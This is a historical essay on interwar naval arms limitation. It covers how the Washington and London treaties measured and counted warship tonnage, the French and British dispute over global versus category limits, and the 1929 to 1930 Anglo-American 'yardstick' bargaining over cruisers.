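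The size of a discrepancy does not reliably show whether a government lied or only read the definition in its own favour. The American carriers exceeded their declared tonnage by 9 per cent, and the Nelson's water came to more than 8 per cent of its limit, while a government could lie about a much smaller amount. Japan, Italy and Germany did lie, declaring less than some of their ships weighed. But a rival who suspected that a 10,000-ton cruiser was 300 tons too heavy would have struggled to prove it, because the builder could answer that it used different allowances and the treaty did not specify which were right.

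## One total for the whole navy or a separate total for each type of ship

Besides agreeing on how to measure a ship's tonnage, the powers had to decide which ships to count under the same ceiling. At Washington they set separate ceilings on the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers, but none for smaller types. From 1926 they argued about how to limit the rest. Under global tonnage, a state would have one ceiling for its whole navy and could divide it among ship types as it liked, while category tonnage would set a separate ceiling for each type.

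France wanted global tonnage, and Italy and several smaller European states agreed. Britain, the United States and Japan wanted category tonnage. According to a 1930 report in the newspaper archive Papers Past, the French prime minister, André Tardieu, said that categories suited the naval powers and global tonnage suited countries with less important navies.

### A fleet of 100,000 tons

Suppose a state may have 100,000 tons of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. If it divides them in the proportions that Britain accepted in 1930, it gets 62,600 tons of cruisers, 27,700 of destroyers and 9,700 of submarines. Britain's fleet is more than five times as large in every type. If the state instead uses the whole total for 1,000-ton submarines, it has 100 of them, nearly twice the submarine tonnage that Britain, the United States and Japan could each have under the 1930 treaty. The First World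 War had shown that submarines could threaten a country with a stronger navy. Hall writes that they brought the Allies close to defeat and that Britain's battle fleets were useless against them.

The British objected that nobody could plan against such a fleet. The table assumes that a rival needs one 10,000-ton cruiser for each cruiser it faces and one 1,500-ton destroyer for each submarine.

| How the owner spends 100,000 tons | Ships | Tonnage the rival needs |
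|---|---|---|
| All on cruisers | 10 cruisers | 100,000 |
| All on submarines | 100 submarines | 150,000 |
| 60,000 on cruisers, 40,000 on submarines | 6 cruisers, 40 submarines | 120,000 |
| Rival knows only the total | Up to 10 cruisers or 100 submarines | 250,000 |

If category ceilings hold the owner to the mix in the third row, the rival needs 120,000 tons. If the rival knows only the total, it needs 250,000 tons to be ready for any mix, which is 130,000 more. A weaker navy had good reason to keep its rivals uncertain about what it would build. In public, the French gave a more modest reason. In the Manawatu Times' *Britain Proposes Numerical Limit* (1927), their delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, says France wanted to decide on its smaller ships according to its special needs. Fanning adds that global tonnage would have let France go on building submarines, its most effective vessels.

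The table overstates the danger, because a navy could not quickly replace cruisers with submarines. New ships took years to build, and rivals would usually learn of them before they were ready. Separate totals for each type of ship, meanwhile, did not have to give every fleet the same mix of ships as Britain's. France could have negotiated a high limit for submarines and a low one for cruisers, but its rivals would have had to agree, and it could not have changed those limits until the treaty ended.

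British planning depended on what France built. Fanning describes a cabinet meeting in May 1927 at which Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, admitted that Britain could accept a limit on small cruisers if France and Italy cut their submarines and destroyers. Britain would then need fewer cruisers to patrol the Mediterranean.

### Deadlock at Geneva

The League of Nations' Preparatory Commission, set up to draft the terms for a general disarmament conference, first met at Geneva in May 1926. The United States took part although it was not a League member. By July, according to Fanning, the French and Italians had persuaded a majority of a naval subcommittee to compare fleets by total tonnage. Britain, the United States, Chile and Argentina filed a minority report. A Geneva newspaper pointed out that the majority included Czechoslovakia, which had no navy, and Poland, which had almost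 none.

When the commission met again in March 1927, the British and French presented rival drafts. According to Papers Past's *Geneva Discussions*, the British delegate, Lord Cecil, argued that the French method would leave wide scope for competition in the size and gun power of ships. The Swedish delegate suggested limiting total tonnage for every state, setting limits by category only for the great powers, and publishing all building programmes in advance. The French offered a compromise that spring, but the commission could not agree on it. France had already turned down an invitation to that summer's Geneva naval conference, partly because the agenda ignored global tonnage.

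### The Anglo-French compromise of 1928

In March 1928 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, raised the matter privately with his French counterpart, Aristide Briand. *The Anglo-French Compromise on Arms Limitation, 1928* (Carlton, 1969) describes the Admiralty's opening offer. The offer divided ships into five classes and let a navy move some tonnage from larger types to smaller ones, though not out of capital ships or carriers.

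The final terms were much looser. In *The British Chargé (Chilton) to the Secretary of State*, Chilton told Washington that the two governments proposed to limit four classes: capital ships, carriers over 10,000 tons, other surface ships with guns above 6 inches and up to 8, and submarines over 600 tons. (Fanning puts the gun line at 7 inches, but the diplomatic notes have 6.) For the last two classes, the same maximum would apply to every power, and each would declare its own figure within it. The French version of the note, *The French Chargé (Sartiges) to the Secretary of State*, says explicitly that no other vessels would be limited.

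The two governments had settled their argument about how to count small ships by exempting them from the limits. A navy could build any number of 10,000-ton cruisers if their guns were no larger than 6 inches. Submarines of 600 tons were also exempt, so a navy could build a hundred of them, or 60,000 tons in all, without using any of its allowance. British Cabinet minutes on the website HKinTexts record the justification that small submarines were defensive. According to a press account held by the National Library of New Zealand, the British doubted this but accepted it to reach an agreement.

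The compromise gave Britain a limit on 8-inch cruisers but no limit on the smaller cruisers it wanted in large numbers. Britain also feared isolation. Carlton quotes Chamberlain as recalling that ministers thought it "better to have one friend" than to face France, Italy and the United States together. France kept its freedom to build small submarines and cruisers, and Britain dropped its objection to excluding trained reservists from the limits on armies. Chamberlain did not mention that concession when he announced the compromise in Parliament, and Washington did not get a full account of it until late September.

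The United States rejected the plan on 28 September 1928. Its note, which Time's *Point Blank* quotes at length, complained that the plan limited the large cruisers suited to American needs and put no limit at all on those with guns of 6 inches or less. The note, as summarized in Papers Past's *Turned Down*, also made these points:

- Cruisers and destroyers with 6-inch guns were especially useful to a country with bases all over the world.
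- A country with a large merchant fleet could prepare its ships in peacetime to carry 6-inch guns.
- Small submarines could be as destructive as large ones and could carry 5-inch guns.

The Americans were arguing for their own interests, but the facts supported them. Britain had the bases, and Fanning writes that several dozen of its merchant ships could mount 6-inch guns in war. A French admiral had even argued that 6-inch cruisers should be left unlimited because they and armed merchant ships could belong to the same class. The objection that the plan left most fighting ships uncounted applied whichever country gained. Lloyd George, the former prime minister, made it in Parliament in a motion, printed in Hansard, regretting that limits on small cruisers and submarines had been abandoned.

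The way the plan became public made things worse. American newspapers published a French letter about it. According to The Spectator (1928), the letter said that the British cared chiefly about limiting large cruisers. The British admiral Howard Kelly later claimed that the Americans would have accepted the plan if Britain had sounded them out privately. Carlton finds this hard to believe, and the arguments in the note suggest he is right. Fanning writes that in Washington, supporters of a larger navy used the affair to press for a bill to build fifteen heavy cruisers and a carrier.

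The American note also offered to let each power vary the share of its total that it gave to each class, within limits the others had agreed in advance. In April 1929 the American delegate Hugh Gibson went further and told the Preparatory Commission that his government was ready to accept the French compromise as a basis. According to a report in Papers Past, each class would have its own tonnage, and a navy could enlarge one class by taking tonnage from another. Gibson did not commit himself to any figures.

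### What the powers agreed in 1930

The French brought this plan to the London conference in January 1930. According to *Tonnage Problem* in Papers Past, a navy would have to give a year's notice before laying down a ship with transferred tonnage. Another report in Papers Past mentions a transfer of perhaps 10 per cent. The Manchester Guardian correctly objected that the real maximum for each class would be uncertain, but the uncertainty is small if the transfer is small. If the owner of the 100,000-ton fleet has ceilings of 60,000 tons for cruisers and 40,000 for submarines, and can enlarge either by a tenth, its rival has to prepare for 66,000 tons of cruisers or 44 submarines. Preparing for both takes 132,000 tons, which is 12,000 more than with fixed categories and 118,000 less than with global tonnage.

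The British replied that there should be no transfers for battleships or carriers, and that in other classes tonnage should move only to smaller types. The final treaty, in the text on NavWeaps, allowed transfers only between light cruisers and destroyers, but in either direction, and limited them to 10 per cent of the ceiling for the type that gained. Britain could therefore add up to 19,220 tons to its light cruisers or 15,000 to its destroyers.

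These were the ceilings, in tons of standard displacement:

| Type | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty also capped the number of heavy cruisers at eighteen for the United States, fifteen for Britain and twelve for Japan. The Americans got more of the large ships they wanted for the Pacific, and the British got more small ones. The United States could also give up any of its last three heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light cruisers. If it gave up all three, its cruiser total would rise to 338,998 tons, 2 tons short of the British total. (The negotiators had first looked for a general formula, the yardstick, to convert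 one kind of cruiser tonnage into another.)

France and Italy did not accept any of these ceilings. Experts at the conference had proposed treating light cruisers and destroyers as a single category for those two countries, according to Papers Past. This would have suited the French, who were building destroyers of well over 2,000 tons. Because the two countries stayed out, the other three added an escape clause. Any of the three threatened by an outside power's new construction could raise its own ceilings after telling the other two why, and they could then raise theirs in proportion.

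Britain made another concession that December. According to the Evening Post's *Naval Tonnage* (1930), Cecil told the Preparatory Commission that navies of up to 100,000 tons could transfer tonnage freely between types of surface ship, but not to submarines. Under that rule, the fleet in the example could become ten cruisers but not a hundred submarines.

### Building up to the boundaries

Each dividing line between categories gave designers a reason to build a ship just on the favourable side of it.

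A cruiser counted as heavy or light according to the guns it actually carried, even if it could take larger ones. Japan's twelve heavy cruisers, built or building, already used up its 108,400-ton allowance for that type. It therefore designed the four ships of the Mogami class as light cruisers, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each in triple turrets, and declared them at 8,500 tons, which was less than they weighed. The designers made it possible to replace each triple turret with a twin 8-inch one, and the navy did so in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired.

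On the declared figures, the change moved 34,000 tons from Japan's light cruisers to its heavy cruisers. Its heavy cruiser force grew from twelve ships totalling 108,400 tons to sixteen totalling 142,400 tons, or from 60 to 79 per cent of the American ceiling. The treaty did not entitle the other powers to a warning. It required a builder to report the calibre of a cruiser's largest gun, but not the number of guns or whether the ship could take bigger ones.

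The line between heavy and light cruisers also encouraged navies to build very large light cruisers. A navy that had no heavy-cruiser tonnage left could still build a light cruiser of up to 10,000 tons and arm it with many 6-inch guns. Japan's Mogami class had fifteen. The United States responded with the Brooklyn class, which also had fifteen, and Britain built the Southampton class with twelve.

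A destroyer could displace no more than 1,850 tons and carry no gun above 5.1 inches. A ship that exceeded either limit counted as a cruiser. A navy could use only 16 per cent of its destroyer tonnage for ships over 1,500 tons. For the United States and Britain that was 24,000 tons, enough for twelve ships of 1,850 tons, so 1,500 tons became the practical limit for most new destroyers. Japan already had, or was building, about two dozen destroyers of roughly 1,700 tons. It could keep them, but could not build any more over 1,500 tons until it was back within its 16 per cent.

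Surface warships of 600 tons or less did not count toward the tonnage totals, whatever their speed or armament. Japan used this exemption to build small, heavily armed torpedo boats. Ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were also exempt if they had no torpedoes, were designed for no more than 20 knots, and had no gun above 6.1 inches and no more than four above 3 inches. The United States built two gunboats, the Erie and Charleston, almost exactly to these limits, at 2,000 tons and 20 knots with four 6-inch guns each. The treaty also exempted a list of named older ships and auxiliaries, which totaled 91,496 tons for the United States and 61,430 for Japan.

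The negotiators closed some gaps. The 1922 treaty had defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count toward the tonnage limit, and Japan had begun one, the Ryujo. The 1930 treaty counted carriers of any size. But it let a navy fit landing decks to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage, and those ships still counted as cruisers. In an exchange of notes, the United States got Japan and Britain to confirm that a navy could replace an old light cruiser only with another light cruiser.

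### Why the ceilings went in 1936

The powers dropped aggregate ceilings because most of them would no longer accept the ratios. According to a statement to a US Senate committee, reproduced on ibiblio, every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States refused to sign another treaty that continued the ratios. Japan wanted the same ceiling as the two largest navies, but Britain and the United States would not agree.

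Limits on the size of individual ships were easier to keep than limits on total tonnage because they were the same for every country, such as 35,000 tons for a battleship. A limit on total tonnage needs a separate number for each country, and those numbers show which country is supposed to be weaker. The size limits still spared each navy the expense of answering a much larger ship. The signatories also had to announce their building plans in advance, which gave them some of the foresight they had wanted from category limits.

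The new rules still divided cruisers by gun size. The signatories agreed to build no more cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches for the time being, and they limited the rest to 8,000 tons, which ruled out any more ships the size of the Brooklyn. Japan had not signed, so it was free to put 8-inch guns on the Mogami class.

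## The attempt of 1929 and 1930 to weight cruiser tons by guns and age

Cruisers were the hardest type to limit, because Britain wanted many small ones with 6-inch guns and the United States wanted fewer ships of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. At Geneva in 1927, Braisted writes, Admiral Hilary Jones, the American navy's leading authority on arms limitation, established that the British demand for seventy or more cruisers came to about 600,000 tons. The General Board had recommended 300,000. By February 1929 the American programme, including ships authorized but not yet begun, had reached thirty-three cruisers, twenty-three of them with 8-inch guns, totalling just over 300,000 tons.

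Equal total tonnage would have satisfied neither the British nor the American navy. The trade magazine Marine Review (1927) quoted a British argument that if the Americans built twenty-five cruisers of 10,000 tons, Britain's right to build fifty of 5,000 tons would be only a "paper balance", unreal in an actual war. To match a high British total, the Americans would have had to greatly enlarge their programme or fill it with small ships that did not suit them.

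### A formula in the President's safe

At a State Department meeting in February 1929, Jones suggested using a formula to value light cruisers with 6-inch guns against a standard ship, the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. With suitable values, the existing British cruisers and the American programme might both fit under 300,000 tons. Such a formula was called a "yardstick", a name that dated back to at least 1921, when Secretary of State Hughes asked the General Board for one before he settled on plain tonnage.

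Hugh Gibson made the idea public at Geneva on 22 April 1929, in the speech in which he also accepted the French plan for transfers between categories. In the text given in the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference* (1929), he offered to consider a method of estimating "equivalent naval values" from factors such as each ship's age, gun calibre and displacement, but gave no numbers. The next day President Herbert Hoover told reporters, who were not to quote him, that tonnage was only one of five or six factors and did not represent ships' fighting strength.

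According to Hall, Gibson went further in private, telling Robert Craigie of the British Foreign Office that a yardstick was "ready in the President's safe". No formula existed. The Secretary of the Navy first asked the General Board for one on 31 May, more than five weeks after the speech. The Board replied that nobody was likely to calculate a ship's combat value accurately, and that if the government had to have a formula, it should use only displacement and age. When Gibson came to London in late June, he had to tell Craigie that the President had sent the yardstick back to the Navy Department for repairs.

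The new Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, proposed his own scheme in July. In Hall's example, 8,100 tons of large cruiser would count the same as 9,000 tons of small cruiser or 10,000 tons of destroyers. (Hall's description of the percentages implies that a ton of the larger ship would count for less, so either the example or the description must be wrong.) The Board rejected this scheme as well. It said that destroyers and cruisers did different work, and it feared that recognizing two sizes of cruiser would oblige the navy to build the smaller one.

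Before the Board replied, Stimson had put the principles to the British, without numerical values. His telegram of 11 July to Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, printed in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929), named displacement, guns and age as the factors. He left out speed, protection and living conditions on the ground that they depended on the other three, and warned that no yardstick would be "a mathematical nicety". A later State Department telegram proposed the new 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser as the standard, a twenty-year life for cruisers, and a comparison of the two fleets as they would stand in 1936.

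Stimson's principles favoured the standard ship, the 8-inch cruiser, because they left out protection. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, an American naval constructor, later called the 8-inch cruiser "an artificial type" because its designers had given up protection for speed and heavier guns.

### The two sets of values

The formula multiplied a ship's tons by two discounts:

equivalent tons = displacement × gun factor × age factor

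A new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns had a factor of 1 for both guns and age, so it counted as 10,000 equivalent tons. Jones proposed this formula in June 1929, according to Price's *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (1989).

Jones put the gun factor for a 6-inch ship at 0.96. According to Braisted, it was so close to 1 because Jones reckoned that hand-loaded 6-inch guns fired fast enough to deliver the same weight of shell as power-operated 8-inch guns, and were just as effective at normal battle ranges. Price gives rates of nine shots a minute for the 6-inch gun and three for the 8-inch. For shells of the same shape, weight rises with the cube of the calibre, so an 8-inch shell is about 2.4 times as heavy as a 6-inch one. At those rates, the 6-inch gun would deliver about a quarter more weight each minute. The General Board preferred the 8-inch gun because American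 cruisers would often work alone and might meet commerce raiders armed with 6-inch guns.

For age, Jones subtracted 2 per cent of the original value each year, which leaves 60 per cent after twenty years. The Board's report of 1 August used a curve:

age factor = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7) ÷ K

Price does not define n or give the values of K, which the Board set out in a table. But if n is the ship's age in years and the ship is worth 50 per cent at twenty, as Braisted says the Board assumed, K must be 972. The ship then loses nothing in its first two years, 1 per cent in its third and 4.5 per cent in its twentieth. (Braisted says that Jones also expected ships to deteriorate faster towards the end. Price, who spells out the rule in Jones's letter, has him subtracting the same amount every year.)

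The table applies both age factors to a 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns, keeping Jones's gun factor of 0.96 throughout.

| Age in years | Jones's age factor | Equivalent tons | Board's age factor | Equivalent tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 6,451 | 1.00 | 6,720 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 6,048 | 0.96 | 6,471 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 5,376 | 0.86 | 5,780 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 4,704 | 0.71 | 4,743 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 4,032 | 0.50 | 3,360 |

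At the end of its life the ship counts as 4,032 equivalent tons on Jones's curve and 3,360 on the Board's. One new standard cruiser would balance about two and a half of these old ships on Jones's curve and about three on the Board's. For twenty such ships the two curves differ by 13,440 tons, more than the tonnage of a treaty cruiser. For the first fifteen years of a ship's life, however, the Board's curve gives the higher value. A navy that knew the ages of its rival's ships could work out which curve suited it better.

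The Board's formula of 1 August had no gun factor. The Board thought a formula that included guns was the least desirable measure, since the result would depend on whatever values someone chose. The formula had started as a way to compare 6-inch ships with 8-inch ships, but even in Jones's version, guns took only 4 per cent off a light cruiser's tonnage, while age took off up to 40 per cent.

### Why the British wanted a low value for their own ships

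Under a ceiling, a country wants its own ships to be given a low value. If the United States built about 300,000 tons of mostly new 8-inch cruisers, and parity meant equal weighted tons, then the less each British ton counted, the more tons Britain could keep. Jones, who had championed the 8-inch cruiser for years, now warned against underrating the 6-inch cruiser in British hands, because Britain had the bases to support it.

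Ramsay MacDonald, who became prime minister in June, pressed repeatedly for the yardstick formula. In a July letter, which Dawes forwarded to Washington in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*, MacDonald wrote that only the yardstick was still needed to complete the agreement. Stimson replied that the gap between the fleets was too wide for the yardstick alone to close. He put British cruisers in service, under construction and authorized at 402,800 tons, and the American total at about 300,000. To make the fleets equal, the average British ton would have had to count for about three-quarters of an American ton.

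In August Stimson proposed 300,000 tons of cruisers for the United States and 330,000 for Britain. MacDonald complained that this gave Britain only 30,000 more tons to offset eight more 8-inch cruisers in the American fleet, and he asked to see the formula behind the margin. Jones and the Board kept applying their yardsticks without telling the British what values they used.

Stimson said he was holding back figures because the two governments should first agree on principles. He also feared that if experts from both sides worked out the formula together, they would quarrel with each other and within their own departments. Another reason, more awkward to admit, was that Washington had no agreed values to show. Jones had supplied some in June, but the Board did not supply its own until August, and the two sets differed. A gun factor of 0.96 would also have disappointed MacDonald, since it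 allowed Britain hardly any extra tonnage for having smaller guns. No document from the negotiation gives this as a motive, but secrecy let Stimson offer a result without defending the steps that led to it.

### From sixty cruisers to fifty

While they waited for the yardstick, the two governments bargained over numbers of heavy (8-inch) and light (6-inch) cruisers.

| Date in 1929 | Proposed by | British cruisers | American cruisers |
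|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | MacDonald | 15 heavy, 45 light | 18 heavy, up to 20 light |
| 8 August | MacDonald | 50 in all | Not specified |
| 15 August | Stimson | 330,000 tons | 23 heavy, 10 light (300,000 tons) |
| 30 August | MacDonald | 15 heavy, 35 light (339,000 tons) | 18 heavy |
| 11 September | Stimson | 339,000 tons | 21 heavy, 15 light (about 315,000 tons) |

At the meeting of 29 July, MacDonald and A. V. Alexander, the First Lord of the Admiralty, said they did not care how large the American lead in 8-inch cruisers was. Gibson took this as the best hope of a settlement. Dawes doubted, in the telegram that carried Gibson's report, that the offer would last, and on 23 August MacDonald refused to accept twenty-three American heavy cruisers.

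His reason was that the Japanese wanted 70 per cent of the American figure, which would give them sixteen heavy cruisers if the United States had twenty-three, one more than Britain's fifteen. If the United States had eighteen, Japan's share would fall to thirteen, and MacDonald thought he might talk the Japanese down to twelve. No yardstick between Britain and the United States could have dealt with this objection, because it concerned a third navy. Braisted found no sign in the American naval papers that Jones or the Board gave it serious thought.

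The plan of 30 August also showed how much age could matter. MacDonald had seemed to promise seven new light cruisers by 1936 but now wanted fourteen, which raised his total by 9,000 tons, and Stimson objected strongly. The increase was larger in equivalent tons because new ships would replace old ones. By Jones's values, replacing a twenty-year-old, 5,000-ton light cruiser with a new one of the same size adds 1,920 equivalent tons but no plain tons.

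### The White House, 11 September 1929

The Board ignored the yardstick in its answer to MacDonald's plan. It asked for twenty-one heavy cruisers, the ten existing ships of the Omaha class and 58,500 tons of new light cruisers. Price gives the total as 315,500 tons and suspects a clerical error, because the parts do not add up to that. Counting the Omahas at their standard displacement of 7,050 tons each gives exactly 339,000 tons, which matches both Hall's total and the British figure.

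Hoover called the admirals to the White House on 11 September. Price's account of the meeting follows a memorandum by the Board's secretary, Captain R. L. Ghormley. When Hoover pointed out that the Board had not used the yardstick, Jones said the Board believed MacDonald had abandoned the idea. Hoover said this was wrong and told Ghormley to apply the factors for displacement and age, which reduced the number of new light cruisers in the Board's plan from about eight to five. Hoover then had him add the gun factor, which reduced it to four and a half.

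Ghormley's memorandum does not give the gun factor he used, but it can be estimated from his result. Twenty-one American heavy cruisers came to 210,000 tons, and Britain's fifteen came to 146,800, the total that the 1930 treaty later allowed for them. To balance the American lead of 63,200 tons, Britain needed an equal lead in light cruisers. Applying the gun factor reduced the American fleet by half a 7,000-ton ship, so the British lead grew by 3,500 tons to 66,700. Dividing 63,200 by 66,700 gives a gun factor of about 0.95. This treats the heavy cruisers on both sides as new, and Ghormley evidently rounded to half a ship, so the true figure could be between about 0.92 and 0.97, a range that includes Jones's 0.96.

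Hoover asked whether twenty-one heavy cruisers, ten Omahas and four new light cruisers were the correct result of the yardstick, and the officers said yes. Admiral Charles Hughes, the Chief of Naval Operations, told him the Board had completed its last study of the cruiser question, then left. That afternoon the Secretary of the Navy brought the Board a draft telegram to London stating that the Board accepted those figures "as representing parity". The members refused to agree because, they said, they had only confirmed the arithmetic.

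Hoover, however, recalled that Jones, Hughes and a third admiral had confirmed the figures as parity under the yardstick, according to Braisted. Both versions may be honest, because Hoover thought of parity as whatever the yardstick produced, while the Board had said all summer that no formula could measure it. After eight in the evening, with officials still visiting its rooms, the Board settled for five new light cruisers. The American fleet would now total 315,500 tons, which explains the figure that puzzled Price.

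Hoover used the formula to cut 23,500 tons from the U.S. Navy's demand in one day. Most of the reduction came from age, because the American ships would be newer. The gun factor made no difference to the final number.

### Three cruisers

The two sides now disagreed only over whether the United States should have twenty-one heavy cruisers or eighteen. In November Dawes described the gap as 30,000 tons out of 2,400,000, according to the Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929).

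By the yardstick, the gap was far smaller. MacDonald had suggested that the Americans build the three disputed ships at 10,000 tons but arm them with 6-inch guns. At a gun factor of 0.96, each would count as 9,600 equivalent tons, so the difference for all three was 1,200 tons. By the Board's formula of 1 August, which ignored guns, there was no difference. The Board still refused. According to a State Department telegram of September, it thought that 6-inch guns on a 10,000-ton ship offered no advantage, and that any light cruisers the navy accepted should be about 7,000 tons. Stimson warned Dawes that the gap could still become serious. If either side had believed the formula, it could have conceded this point and given up almost nothing.

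### The bargain of 1930

By the time the London conference opened in January 1930, Hoover had found a more sympathetic naval adviser, Admiral William Pratt. The American delegation drafted a plan that gave up the three disputed ships and doubled the allowance of new light cruisers from 35,000 tons to 70,000. Jones defended the Board's figures, arguing that the United States could never equal Britain in bases and merchant ships and so needed cruisers with "long range and greater power of survival". The formula had no factor for either quality and reflected them only to the extent that a larger ship was likely to have more of both.

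On 3 February MacDonald told Stimson that Britain could not possibly accept more than eighteen. The next day Stimson remarked on "the futility" of the yardstick. Jones, who thought he might have invented it, replied that it was meant only for specific programmes at a particular time. Hoover approved the eighteen-cruiser plan on 5 February.

The treaty adopted the figure of eighteen and measured cruisers in plain tons, with no gun or age factor. It allowed the United States to exchange each of its last three heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light cruisers. The negotiators chose this rate so that the American and British cruiser fleets would be equal in plain tons if the United States made all three exchanges. Giving up three heavy cruisers freed 30,000 tons, and the American total of 323,500 tons was 15,500 below the British one. The sum is 45,500 tons, and a third of that is 15,166, with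 the fraction dropped.

The option valued light cruisers much less than the yardstick had. If 15,166 tons of light cruiser replace 10,000 tons of heavy cruiser, each light cruiser ton is worth 0.66 of a heavy cruiser ton. All the ships would be new, so age cannot explain the difference from Jones's 0.96. On paper this was a good rate for the American navy, which could get two 7,500-ton light cruisers for each heavy cruiser it gave up, but the navy wanted the heavy cruisers.

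The treaty also allowed the United States to complete only sixteen of its eighteen heavy cruisers by the end of 1936. The Secretary of the Navy, Charles Adams, told senators that this was a concession to Japan, which was insisting on a ratio of 10 to 7. Japan's twelve heavy cruisers would equal three-quarters of the American total if the United States had sixteen, compared with two-thirds if it had eighteen.

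The U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930) summarizes the hearings that May. Pratt preferred the option to the Board's plan because it offered the full 339,000 tons, "absolute equality of tonnage", without forcing the navy to build any ship smaller than 10,000 tons. Adams and two other admirals agreed that the treaty gave parity with Britain, but nine officers said that it did not. Admiral Hughes objected that with eighteen heavy cruisers the United States would have fewer tons than Britain, and Rear Admiral Hough that with fifteen it would have equal tons but the wrong ships. Both were right, since the treaty let the United States choose either number but each choice left it unequal to Britain in one of these ways.

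### Whether the yardstick was camouflage

Stimson later recalled that Jones himself had dismissed the yardstick as camouflage during the White House meeting. A good deal of evidence supports that view. On 27 June, before Washington had agreed on any values, Gibson told Craigie that each country could state its minimum needs, the two minimums could count as parity, and the yardstick could be "made to fit in with the result". Hall concludes that the yardstick had become a "mere public relations exercise". Washington also asked Japan to prepare a yardstick, but neither the British nor the Americans ever consulted one from Tokyo.

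The argument for the formula is that it gave both governments a reason to resume talks. At the end of 1928 they were on worse terms than they had been for years, and their last conference had failed over cruisers. Gibson's speech let Hoover accept fewer tons than Britain and still call it "parity", and it let MacDonald discuss a larger British total without appearing to claim superiority. It also helped that both countries had new leaders who wanted to save money, and that Austen Chamberlain, the Conservative foreign secretary, had hinted at naval equality in January, before Gibson spoke. The two governments might have reopened talks without the formula, though probably not as quickly.

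The charge therefore accurately describes how they reached their numbers, except for the 23,500 tons that Hoover removed on 11 September. MacDonald made the largest concession of the summer, from sixty cruisers to fifty, without having seen any values.

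## Getting more fighting power from each ton

The treaties ended up counting cruisers in plain tons, so a ton of rivets used up as much of the limit as a ton of armour. Before 1922 a designer who wanted thicker armour could ask for a bigger ship, but on a treaty cruiser the designer had to save that weight elsewhere. According to *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships*, a British naval engineering paper, the Washington treaty increased the demand for lighter machinery because a ship could gain guns or armour only at the expense of its engines or the crew's living space.

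### A cruiser's weight budget

The table gives an approximate budget for a British cruiser of the mid-1920s with eight 8-inch guns and engines of 80,000 horsepower.

| Part of the ship | Tons | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hull and fittings | 5,500 | 55% |
| Machinery | 1,800 | 18% |
| Armour | 1,000 | 10% |
| Guns and ammunition | 1,000 | 10% |
| Equipment, crew and stores | 700 | 7% |

The machinery figure is based on the British paper, whose comparison of boilers implies a total of about 50 pounds per horsepower. The other rows are rounded estimates, and each navy divided weights among the categories differently.

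The hull accounts for more than half the ship's weight, so even a small percentage saved there frees many tons for other uses. Making the hull a tenth lighter frees 550 tons, enough to increase the armour by more than half, while the same percentage cut in guns and ammunition frees only 100 tons.

Speed took up a lot of tonnage. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so reaching 33 knots takes about twice as much power as reaching 26. In an article on new German construction, the U.S. Naval Institute (1929) estimated that halving the power of a 10,000-ton cruiser would save 1,000 tons. A navy willing to accept a slower ship could save that weight without any new technology.

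### Welding, stronger steel and aluminium

In a riveted hull, the plates must overlap so that rivets can pass through both. On a plate 5 feet wide, a 5-inch overlap adds about 8 per cent to the weight. Where a bulkhead meets a deck, the builder needs an angle bar riveted to both. Electric welding melts the edges together, which removes the need for most of the overlaps and angle bars. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, welding could save 800 tons on a 10,000-ton ship, but this figure included replacing heavy castings in the machinery with welded parts.

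A stronger steel can carry the same load with a thinner plate. Ducol, which the Scottish steelmaker David Colville & Sons developed in the 1920s, contained extra manganese and broke at about 37 to 43 tons per square inch, compared with under 32 for ordinary shipbuilding steel. But stronger steel is no stiffer than ordinary steel, so a plate four-fifths as thick buckles at about 64 per cent of the stress. Rust also takes a larger share of a thin plate. For both reasons, designers could not cut thickness in proportion to strength. Ducol was also harder to weld than mild steel. The U.S. Naval Institute article estimated that stronger steel, more careful design and lower safety factors might together save 10 per cent of the metal, or 500 to 600 tons.

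Aluminium weighs about a third as much as steel, so it suited furniture, ladders, ventilation ducts and light partitions. Replacing 100 tons of steel fittings with aluminium parts of the same size would save about 65 tons, though parts that need to be stiff must be thicker, which reduces the saving. Aluminium also loses its strength in a fire, and the light alloys of the 1920s corroded in salt water. According to the British paper, designers still used very light alloys only for parts that carried no load.

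The savings cannot simply be added together, since a welded hull contains less metal for stronger steel to save.

### Lighter steam plant

Steam at higher pressure and temperature does more work per pound and takes up less space, so the boilers, pipes and turbines can be smaller. The U.S. Naval Institute article put the machinery of American light cruisers at about 34 pounds per horsepower. The British figure of 50 may cover more, since it includes the steering gear, distilling plant and workshop machines. By the article's estimate, high-pressure steam, welding and light alloys would bring a 100,000-horsepower plant down to 20 or 25 pounds per horsepower, saving roughly 400 to 600 tons.

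The British engineers were more cautious about how much weight they could save with existing types of machinery. Burning oil faster in each boiler saved little. Even destroyers, which forced their boilers 30 to 40 per cent harder than cruisers did, saved only about a pound per horsepower. That comes to 36 tons on an 80,000-horsepower cruiser, and the boilers wore out sooner. Faster-turning propellers allowed lighter shafts and gears, which mattered more because propeller speed directly affected some 40 per cent of the machinery's weight. But fast propellers waste power and can damage their own blades.

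Some savings made a ship look better on paper than it was at sea. A navy could fit smaller condensers and still reach full power on trials in cold water with clean tubes, but the same ship might fall short in the tropics. The British paper warned readers of the press that if two 10,000-ton cruisers had the same speed and protection but one carried more guns, its designers had probably given up something less visible, such as reliable engines or fast loading.

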